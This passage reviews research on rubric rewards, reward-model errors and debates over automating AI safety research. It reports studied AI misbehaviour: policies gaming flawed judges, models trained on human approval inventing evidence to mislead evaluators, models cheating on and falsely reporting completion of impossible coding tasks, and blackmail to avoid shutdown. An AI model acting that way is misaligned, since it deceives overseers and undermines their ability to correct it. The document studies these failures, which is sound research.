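which estimates how much of the spread in the scores is real. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, examined 49 assessments and found that each script needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Since every comparison covers two scripts, 100 scripts would take 500 to 700 comparisons for the lower figure and 1,300 to 1,850 for the higher one. Kinnear and colleagues analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons for every script are generally enough, though they recommend aiming for 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. Such guidelines are easy to misread. Some researchers count how often each script appears, while others divide the number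 of comparisons by the number of scripts, which gives half the figure.

The reliability of 0.9 describes the pooled judgments of many examiners, so it isn't directly comparable to the reliability of a single essay marker. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ten ordinary markers, each with a reliability of 0.5, would reach 0.91 as a group.

The reliability figure can also be too high when a system chooses pairs adaptively, using earlier results to decide which scripts to compare next. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) discusses 150 English essays for which reliability was higher on the adaptive comparisons alone than on those comparisons combined with two further sets of comparisons. According to *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022), an influential claim that comparative judgment is more reliable than rubrics came from an adaptive study.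 The figure may also be too high when judges apply different standards.

Holmes, Black and Morin (2017), in *Rank ordering versus marking*, made a more direct comparison for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. For each of three history questions, 12 to 15 examiners put 60 answers in order and also compared them in pairs. The results closely matched each other and the marks from a conventional mark scheme. Individual examiners agreed with the principal examiner equally well whether they ranked or marked the answers. The study could not test paired comparison this way because that method gives only one pooled order. The examiners who ranked and compared answers had a description of what a good answer contains, so the study compared detailed criteria with looser ones rather than with no criteria.

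### How a rubric becomes a reward

AI developers usually use a separate rubric for each prompt and do not show it to the model being trained. An expert or a model writes the criteria. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, one model extracted a research goal from each published paper and drafted 15 criteria for a good research plan, and a second model kept the best ten. During training, a grader model checks each answer against the rubric, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

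In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of deciding how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A formula puts the full correction at 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies a slightly simplified version of their rubric to two imaginary answers. Answer A explains everything well but recommends 500 units. Answer B recommends the right dose but leaves out some of the explanation.

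| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units in four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem at first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows each step of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what one of the test results means | 0.3 | Yes | No |
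| Warns against correcting too quickly | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Both answers earn 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, so training reinforces them equally, although A could harm the patient and B is merely brief. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote the rubrics to treat an answer as invalid if it missed an essential criterion, such as the dose. In the weighted sum, however, omitting the dose lowers the reward by only 19%.

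A developer could give a reward of zero to any answer that misses an essential criterion. But a weak policy might then receive zero for nearly every answer, leaving training with little to reinforce.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, separate tied answers by treating criteria like exam questions. Each criterion *j* has a difficulty *b*ⱼ and a discrimination *a*ⱼ, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality *z* meets the criterion with probability

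P(meets criterion *j*) = Φ(*a*ⱼ(*z* − *b*ⱼ))

where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains which criteria the answer met and missed, starting from an assumption that most answers are of middling quality. Policies trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than policies trained on weighted sums, with one training run for each method.

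This method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. It also weights each criterion by how much it reveals about that quality, which may differ from how much the criterion matters. For example, if most answers got the bicarbonate dose right regardless of their other faults, the dose would reveal little about overall quality, but a wrong dose would still be dangerous.

### What Rubrics as Rewards compared

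Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations, each with grading criteria written by physicians. They tested the model on 1,000 other conversations from HealthBench. In the three rubric conditions below, the grader read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating, instead of adding up scores for each criterion.

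| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, with no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall rating, with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Compared with the plain overall rating, a reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 percentage points, a rubric alone by 8.1, and a rubric written using the reference answer by 12.0. Much of the benefit therefore came from having an expert-approved answer, whether or not anyone turned it into criteria.

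The physicians' rubrics scored slightly lower than the model's, but the difference is too small to rank them, since what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another in the paper. In that other comparison, the score was 38.8% without the labels showing each criterion's importance and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. This fits Dawes's finding about human judges that choosing the right things to look for matters more than weighting them precisely.

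Generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. One version of the training graded every answer on whether it was correct, complete, concise and helpful. Gunjal and colleagues explain that such criteria miss what a particular prompt requires. To judge whether an answer to the bicarbonate question was correct, a grader would already have to know the safe dose, which the specific rubric supplies. General criteria can still help when combined with specific ones. The grader for the research plans also checked the part of the plan relevant to each specific criterion against seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws, and both kinds of criteria improved the results.

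The overall ratings in this experiment came from a model, so it does not show that rubrics are better than experts' overall verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues did not train a reward model on physicians' preferences for comparison. HealthBench also scores answers with a rubric, which may favour policies trained on rubrics. Multiple-choice science questions avoid this problem, and training with rubrics was up to 7% better on them, in relative terms, than training on overall ratings.

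### Adding up criteria or giving one grade

Gunjal and colleagues also compared adding up scores on each criterion with showing the grader the rubric and asking for one rating, which worked better overall. With a single rating, the grader could give a very low grade to an answer with a dangerous dose, however many other criteria the answer met. But a developer can't see how the grader weighed the criteria, so some of the judgment becomes tacit again.

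This result seems to conflict with the evidence that formulas combine experts' observations better than the experts do, but the two kinds of study used different tests. Studies of formulas usually compared predictions with outcomes such as students' grades, while this study compared policies by their scores on another rubric. A developer who had outcome data could use it to test both methods on the same answers.

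*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) points out that yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques can express more but are hard to turn into a number. Describing several levels of performance for each criterion is a compromise.

### Working out criteria from preferences

Experts who cannot state their criteria may still reveal them through their choices. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, had a language model infer criteria from pairs of answers in four steps:

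1. For each pair, the model proposes criteria that would explain why the preferred answer is better.
2. It judges the pair again using those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises the criteria and tries again.
3. A program collects the criteria from many pairs and selects a small, varied set, leaving out ones that largely repeat each other.
4. The process continues with new pairs until the set stops changing, and the model then groups the criteria under a few headings.

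The process settled on about 60 criteria under five headings after 70 pairs. With this rubric, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the better answer 80.91% of the time on a standard test for reward models. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%.

Qwen3-8B reached most of that accuracy without the rubric from the 70 pairs, which added about 6.5 percentage points. The model could therefore already predict many of people's preferences between answers, but it may be much worse at predicting those of a particular specialist. The test also covered general chat, reasoning, coding and safety, where people may find it easier to state what they want than when judging research proposals.

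An inferred criterion can also fit an expert's choices without being the reason for them. Suppose an expert prefers seven proposals for their sharp questions, and all seven are also short. The criterion "is concise" would fit every choice and pass the check in step 2. The developer could catch this mistake by asking the expert to compare a short, vague proposal with a long, sharp one. Choosing new pairs that the candidate criteria rank differently should expose such mistakes faster than choosing pairs at random.

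Some systems keep revising the rubric during training as the policy's answers change. Shan and Shao warn that the criteria may then drift, because the rubric and the policy influence each other. Fresh verdicts from experts would give the developer something fixed to check the rubric against.

### Physicians' criteria and RubricsTree

HealthBench is one of the largest attempts to get experts to write down their criteria. For it, 262 physicians from 26 specialties wrote more than 48,000 criteria, nearly ten for each conversation (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A subset called HealthBench-Consensus contains only criteria on which the physicians agreed strongly, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care when necessary. These make a dependable reward, but they leave out the finer judgments on which good physicians differ.

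Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Google, built RubricsTree to avoid writing a new rubric for every conversation. A lead physician and eight health researchers and engineers reviewed about 4,000 real questions from users of a health assistant. They produced a tree of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, with broad abilities at the top and specific checks at the ends of the branches. For each question, a model works down the tree and selects the relevant checks.

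Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it. If the tree has four main branches, one of them splits into two, and one of those two splits into five checks, each of the five has a weight of 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/5, or 1/40. Nobody has to choose weights by hand, but a check's weight depends on how many others share its branch. Splitting one safety check into five would give each a fifth of the original weight.

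Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree with an earlier system whose grader scores answers on broad principles. With RubricsTree, agreement between the automated grader and a panel of human experts rose from an ICC of 0.291 to 0.876, and from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787. Only one of the panel's six members was a physician, and the panel overlapped slightly with the group that had written the criteria.

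### Better judgment or an easier question

Agreement can rise because graders judge better or because their questions are easier. Two physicians may disagree about whether a reply gives good advice but agree that it mentions the patient's high cholesterol. Kappa compares answers criterion by criterion, so the experts seem to have answered RubricsTree's yes-or-no questions in one case and the earlier system's broader questions in the other. If so, much of the increase could come from the change of questions. Agreement under RubricsTree was perfect for questions about users' health data, where a grader can often look for particular facts, and lowest for medical explanations (kappa 0.657).

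The same problem affects comparisons of two answers. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowdworkers were right 73% of the time when they sorted students' short answers into categories and 86% of the time when they compared two answers. But a random guess between two answers is right half the time, and in some pairs one answer may be obviously better.

Experts can also agree with a model more when they see its suggestion first. They agreed with the model's selection of relevant criteria from RubricsTree 80.6% of the time when they made their own selection, and 92.7% of the time when they checked and corrected the model's. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can do much of the experts' work, but the experts may also have accepted choices they would not have made themselves.

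Two other tests provide better evidence for RubricsTree. In one, the researchers gave the health assistant plausible but false user data, such as invented blood-pressure readings. RubricsTree scored the resulting answers lower than the originals in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of question, while the earlier system did so in only 49% to 58%. This result does not depend on anyone's opinion, because the researchers knew which answers rested on false data. However, the test favors RubricsTree, whose criteria include checks on whether an answer uses the right data.

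In the other test, Zhang and colleagues used RubricsTree as the reward to train three small models, whose scores on HealthBench-Consensus rose by 40% to 67% in relative terms. Other physicians had written the HealthBench criteria, so the models had learned something beyond RubricsTree's own list. With larger models, much of the improvement came from including the criteria in the prompt, which needs no training.

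Neither test shows whether the total score matches clinicians' overall judgment. To find out, the researchers could ask clinicians who have never seen the criteria to compare pairs of answers, and check how often RubricsTree gives the preferred answer a higher total.

### When to use each

Rubrics are easier to inspect and correct than reward models. A physician reading the bicarbonate rubric could see that it deducts too few points for a wrong dose and change the weight within minutes. If a reward model made the same mistake, she would have to notice it from the scores, and the developer would have to collect more verdicts and retrain the model. Written criteria also let a developer explain a score. Holmes and colleagues say that an exam system using comparative judgment would still need a way to show how it had placed each candidate.

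Which approach costs less depends on the number of prompts. A rubric for one conversation can grade any number of answers to it, but may be useless for the next conversation. A reward model needs many verdicts at the start, but can then grade answers to new prompts too. For a single batch of work, comparisons can cost more because, according to AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, many examiners have to see each piece.

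Overall verdicts can reflect qualities that nobody has listed, and the articulability gap is meant to measure that part of a judgment. Rubrics can also encourage work that meets the criteria without being better. Holmes and colleagues warn that detailed mark schemes may lead teachers to concentrate on whatever earns marks. In the co-scientist experiments, the policy wrote longer and longer plans, partly because a longer plan is likely to satisfy more criteria, until the researchers limited the length.

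A developer can test a rubric with a fairly small number of overall verdicts. Experts who have not seen the rubric would compare pairs of answers with equal rubric totals, like the two about bicarbonate. If they nearly always preferred the answer with the right dose, the rubric would need to give the dose more weight or include a rule that no answer can pass without the right dose. If they consistently preferred one answer for a reason missing from the rubric, the developer could add that reason as a criterion and test the revised rubric on new pairs.

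## Training experiments in which the reward contains errors

Calculations suggest that a policy can learn to exploit even an accurate judge. Researchers have tested this by training models either on a correct reward that they corrupted on purpose or on the scores of a judge whose accuracy they had measured. They then assessed the trained policy's answers with a separate, reliable check. If the reward rises while true quality stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward's errors. Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics or code, where researchers can easily tell which answers are right.

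### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a small language model, on 374 short Python problems. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and unit tests scored them. The researchers reversed the test results for the whole group with a set probability.

When trained on correct results, the policy averaged 0.89 on problems outside its training set. Reversing the results for up to 20% of groups lowered this score by less than one percentage point, reversing 30% lowered it by about two, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. The true losses could be larger, since the margin of error at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

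Reversing a whole group exactly reverses the update, so the average update still points the right way as long as most groups keep their correct results. Reversing the results of individual answers did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups, though the lower figure comes from only two runs. An expert may misjudge one proposal and judge the next correctly, so her random errors are more like individual reversals. The results for whole groups therefore probably overstate how much random error in expert verdicts a policy can tolerate.

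Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether the code would pass them. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores rose. They trained only one policy with each judge, but the decline looks more like the policy exploiting the judge's errors than learning slowly.

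### Errors that a policy can exploit

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a program that checked answers to sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another approved any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, a policy trained with the correct checker reached a true accuracy of 85.6%, while accuracy stalled at 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and fell to 0.6% with the "python" error.

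The two words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. The policy trained on "Certainly" mostly put the word in front of sound arithmetic, whereas the policy trained on "python" wrote imitation code and then invented its output. To predict such effects, Egashira and colleagues calculated whether the correct checker scored answers containing a trigger above or below average. Triggers that went with bad answers led to collapse if they were common. If they were rare, they tended to disappear, because the correct part of the reward discouraged them before the policy had much chance to learn them.

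The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. One version approved wrong answers that were close to the right one, either above or below it, and the policy's accuracy stalled. A version that approved such answers only on one side of the right one made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, probably because the policy learned to err in that direction.

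Wrongly rejecting good answers did much less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. When the checker rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and another learned to confuse the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects good proposals in an unfamiliar format may only teach the policy to change the format. If she approves bad proposals that use a fashionable phrase, the policy may learn to use the phrase instead of writing good proposals.

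Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a policy could learn to trigger caused plateaus or collapse. In one study, a judge tended to approve stock opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, some unit tests passed incorrect programs, but the policy did not learn to write more of these programs. The faulty tests raised the training reward by about eight points and left accuracy on new problems essentially unchanged.

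It is hard to tell in advance which errors a policy will exploit. In one reviewed study, researchers gave judges eight biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A developer who stopped the test after 50 steps would have thought all eight were harmless.

### Why studies of wrong labels disagree

Some researchers have reported that models can learn from very bad labels. Shao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with supposedly wrong answer keys, and it came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct ones. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and their model still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

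Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the supposedly wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' data were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised an equivalent expression. Eight of the first 20 answers they examined were correct, and they removed 16.4% of the dataset after a fuller check.

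Training on the remaining wrong answers gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on correct ones. It was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required format. Zhu and Kang also tried several training methods meant to cope with errors, but with half the labels wrong, even the best method scored over 3% lower on MATH-500 than ordinary training on correct labels.

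Real human mistakes led to similar losses. Researchers found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples of questions translated into database queries. Five models trained on the original labels were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This result may be a better guide to expert verdicts than results from artificial noise, because people made the errors while trying to label correctly.

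The results of Lv and colleagues are compatible with these findings because they reversed rewards at random, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time. The wrong keys in the mathematics experiment also came from a model's own mistakes, so a policy could earn rewards by repeating errors it already tended to make. Gupta and Joshi class these labels as errors a policy cannot exploit, and accuracy did fall gradually, by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with all of them wrong. But Zhu and Kang describe the policy as exploiting its existing flaws, so there is no sharp boundary between errors a policy can exploit and errors it cannot. Expert mistakes that are common in a model's training text could have the same effect.

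The effect of reward errors also depends on the model. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, but models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the test's problems when given only the first 60% of the text, so many of them were probably in its training data. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the error tolerance they found may not extend to other models.

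### The 81% and 92% figures

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 answers, half of them correct, and then used some of those judges to train a small model in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

This does not establish a general threshold, because nobody tested a judge that fell between the two figures and all the results come from one small policy. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, rewards that were right only 60% of the time produced a large improvement because the errors were random.

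On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a *J* of about 0.62. Rad and colleagues' result implies that random errors at that rate should only have slowed the policy's learning. The decline suggests that the judge's errors were systematic, or that the judge was less accurate on the policy's answers than on the test.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which questions are used to test it. On the standard questions, the rule-based program math-verify scored 67% and the language model Qwen3-4B scored 92%. On a harder set, math-verify scored 76% and Qwen3-4B scored 72.4%.

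The judges in these tests could also see the correct answer. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the standard questions fell from 92% to 74.4% without it. A judge of research proposals has no correct answer to consult, so the lower figure is more relevant.

### How far the results apply to fuzzy tasks

A policy should be able to exploit a judge's errors on any task. Fuzzy tasks may give it more opportunities, since a proposal can win approval through its tone, length, claims and choice of citations, while the answer to a sum mostly has to be correct. The particular error rates in these experiments are much less likely to carry over to other tasks.

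Experiments with rubrics come closer to fuzzy tasks. In a study of medical answers that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak judge decided which criteria each answer met. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric itself probably rewarded the wrong things, a problem that a more accurate judge could not correct. However, the study's reference judgments came from other AI models, not physicians.

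### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a policy trained on imitations of human judgment would also fool real people. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five readers, many of whom were teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write their own tests.

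The reading policies learned from reward models fitted to human judgments, either about the reading task or about chatbot answers in general. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest unit tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
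|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers became more convincing. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance.

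On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage and made fewer self-contradictory arguments. The programming model's incorrect code was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not miss the errors through lack of effort.

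When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models answered correctly more often and, when wrong, misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the faulty reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The experiment used small models from 2023 and evaluators with little time, so it does not show how often specialists with a full day would be fooled.

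Later experiments suggest that the problem persists. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), policies earned rewards for changing a listener's belief. After 100 training steps with a stubborn listener, the number of invented claims in arguments about court cases rose from about one per game to more than six. This shows that the reward encouraged invented claims, but not whether an expert would have believed them.

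*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that changes that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to use plenty of information, but it reduced the share of accurate claims made by the most persuasive models. However, one kind of further training raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without clearly affecting persuasiveness.

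### Length, fluency and confidence

An assertive, flattering or long-winded style can lead people to approve flawed answers, according to earlier research cited by Wen and colleagues. In their own reading task, training increased the number of wrong answers that evaluators accepted with complete confidence.

AI judges have similar weaknesses. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), five models served as judges, using the same rubrics to train a small model to answer medical questions. Under one judge, gpt-oss-120b, 97% of the small model's answers reached the 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training. The same judge had been right about 96% of the answers in VerifyBench, so accuracy at checking definite answers did not prevent it from rewarding length.

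When answers were cut off at the length limit, this policy scored 0.208 on HealthBench, below the untrained model's 0.266. With a much higher limit, all five judges' policies beat the untrained model, so the truncation probably explains much of the low score. Another judge's policy scored 0.296 with answers averaging 3,869 characters. A length penalty during training cut the average to 1,815 characters and raised the score to 0.314, so the extra text had not been useful.

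Fluency is hard to separate from quality because clear writing is itself a virtue. To test its influence, a developer could have a colleague rewrite proposals from before and after training in a common style, keeping the ideas the same, and see whether experts still prefer the later ones. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers. To test the effect of confidence, the colleague could change "will" to "may" in half the copies and compare the experts' verdicts.

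Methods designed for random errors may not correct systematic ones. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, altered preference labels so that they wrongly favoured shorter answers. When at least 20% of the labels were wrong, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Checking judges during training

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. In one study they cite, a judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.

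When the reward comes from expert verdicts, a developer could mix answers from before and after training and ask experts to judge them without knowing which are which. These experts should have more time and better information than those who supplied the training labels, because otherwise the same tricks may fool them. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way.

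A separate judge meant to measure the true quality of outputs can also fail. In one reviewed study, policies trained by reasoning models produced outputs that also fooled this stronger AI judge. The policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

Planting flaws gives researchers answers they know are wrong, even when nobody can say which of the policy's own answers are wrong. A researcher could take good proposals, remove a necessary control condition or insert a false claim about earlier work, and mix them with unaltered ones. The share of altered proposals that experts approve estimates their false positive rate. With about 65 altered proposals from each stage of training, the researcher would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one from 41% to 65% in the reading task.

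The planted flaws should appear in work written in the policy's current style, since polished writing may hide them better. Even then, they may be easier to spot than flaws a policy discovers itself. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had recognised deliberately planted bad behaviour in one model almost perfectly. It did little better than chance on the misleading programs written by their own model.

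Developers can also withhold the reward when judges disagree. Liu and colleagues had two AI judges score each answer and ignored the answer in training if the scores differed by more than 30% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, scores of 8 and 6 would count as 7, but scores of 9 and 5 would have no effect on the policy.

Training on the average of the two judges' scores gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, below the 0.338 from the better judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised it to 0.347. A version that also gave more weight to confident judges reached 0.364, but it used a different pair of judges, one of which also graded the final test. If both judges score long answers higher, however, they will agree and the policy will keep writing long answers.

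Occasionally using a more reliable judge may help with shared errors. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that using the correct checker at one step in ten largely overcame the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. For research proposals, the nearest equivalent to the correct checker might be a panel with plenty of time and access to pilot results, which would be far too expensive to use at every second step.

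## Arguments about tasks with neither reliable verdicts nor outcomes

On some tasks, experts' verdicts are doubtful and nobody can safely wait for the outcome. The clearest example is research on whether an advanced AI system is safe. A developer cannot release a system that might cause a catastrophe just to find out whether it does.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan for automating this research. Under the plan, each generation of AI agents studies the safety of the next, more capable one. At each stage, the agents and the humans working with them estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

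### How safety research could go wrong unnoticed

The argument begins with the claim that safety research includes tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers cannot directly measure how an advanced system will behave when it has a real chance to do harm. They measure substitutes, such as its honesty in staged conversations, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger. Bowkis and colleagues think people make this judgment badly, but their evidence is mostly historical, such as the long-held belief in the aether.

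Nobody seems to have measured how often safety researchers misjudge finished evidence. The earlier experiments on judging research proposals and predicting results show that such verdicts can be unreliable, but not that safety researchers err in a consistent direction, which the argument requires.

The next premise is that training an agent on reviewers' approval concentrates its errors where reviewers miss them, because the training discourages only the mistakes they catch. This premise has the best experimental support. In the reading and programming experiments, training made wrong answers more convincing, although the evaluators were not safety specialists.

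Current models also fake success on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. The testers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but a reviewer of new research would not know whether a task was possible.

Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

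Bowkis and colleagues add that errors in AI research will be correlated, because the agents share training data and often the same weights. Correlated errors can make a safety estimate badly wrong even if every paper is sound on its own terms. Suppose ten papers each report a test that an agent passes 80% of the time if it is not scheming and 20% of the time if it is. The probability of scheming was 50% before the tests, and the agent passes all ten. Each paper also rests on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a scheming agent passes as often as one that is not scheming. If the ten assumptions are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 76,000. If all the papers share one assumption, it falls only to about 1 in 11.

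Experiments support part of this premise. Nine AI judges were about as useful as two independent ones, as described earlier. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine AI agents that chose their own research directions quickly converged on a few ideas, and assigning each agent a different direction prevented this. But agents that share ideas don't necessarily make the same mistakes, and human researchers also have mistakes in common. A better test would measure whether agents' conclusions share more errors than those of separate human teams.

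The last premise is that researchers cannot correct these mistakes by trial and error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, compares the problem to drug testing. Giving a drug to patients is informative but can kill them, and safe tests in a petri dish may not predict what happens in a patient. Research on making AI profitable has intermediate options, since a developer can let a model trade with pretend money, then with real money, and survive the losses. Safety research may have no safe test that is as informative.

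This premise matters most, because if trials were safe, the other problems would mainly waste time. It rests on the analogy, on reasoning about how bad a failure would be, and on how much weaker systems resemble stronger ones. If dangerous behaviour takes similar forms in both, researchers can study it safely in the weaker ones.

### The case that alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike thinks the evidence from current models is encouraging. *Alignment is not solved* describes automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. Simple fixes also worked well. After the company added training data aimed at "agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, the problem essentially disappeared from its models.

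Leike also argues that people could leave aligning a superintelligence to a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. They could still understand the model's work, because it would be at their own level in their own field. The argument assumes that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research, which Leike had said earlier in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

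Bowkis and colleagues dispute that assumption. A reader can understand every sentence of a safety paper and still misjudge whether its results will hold for a more capable system. Leike suggests filtering the results of many attempts and replicating the most interesting ones many times. Replication would remove random errors, but a flawed test of honesty would give the same wrong answer each time. If people could recognise the repeated error, they could still instruct the agents to avoid it.

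The two sides disagree more about how far the evidence extends than about current models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, also calls most current models "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have been better aligned, but considers the improvement too small given the higher stakes. Leike himself calls the auditing measure very imperfect and says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can understand what their models produce.

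His strongest point is that much alignment research has measurable goals. Wen and colleagues had agents train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, while two researchers who spent seven days tuning existing methods recovered 23%. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

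The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers had proposed ideas for. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. The result is still strong evidence that agents can do useful safety research when a benchmark can grade it.

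Chen and colleagues distinguish this from the work that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where a fallible person decides whether a result is good. Benchmarks can mislead too. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production model, it raised the score by only half a point, which could have been noise. The agents also found shortcuts, such as guessing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Somebody still has to judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

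### Judging the process as well as the work

If reviewers cannot judge a piece of research well, they may still be able to judge the process that produced it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the example of a string theory textbook. One reader might check its claims directly, while another might rely on peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. The two kinds of evidence can support each other. For example, a manager who can catch accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones can still trust a programmer's code if she has good reason to think the programmer is not hiding any.

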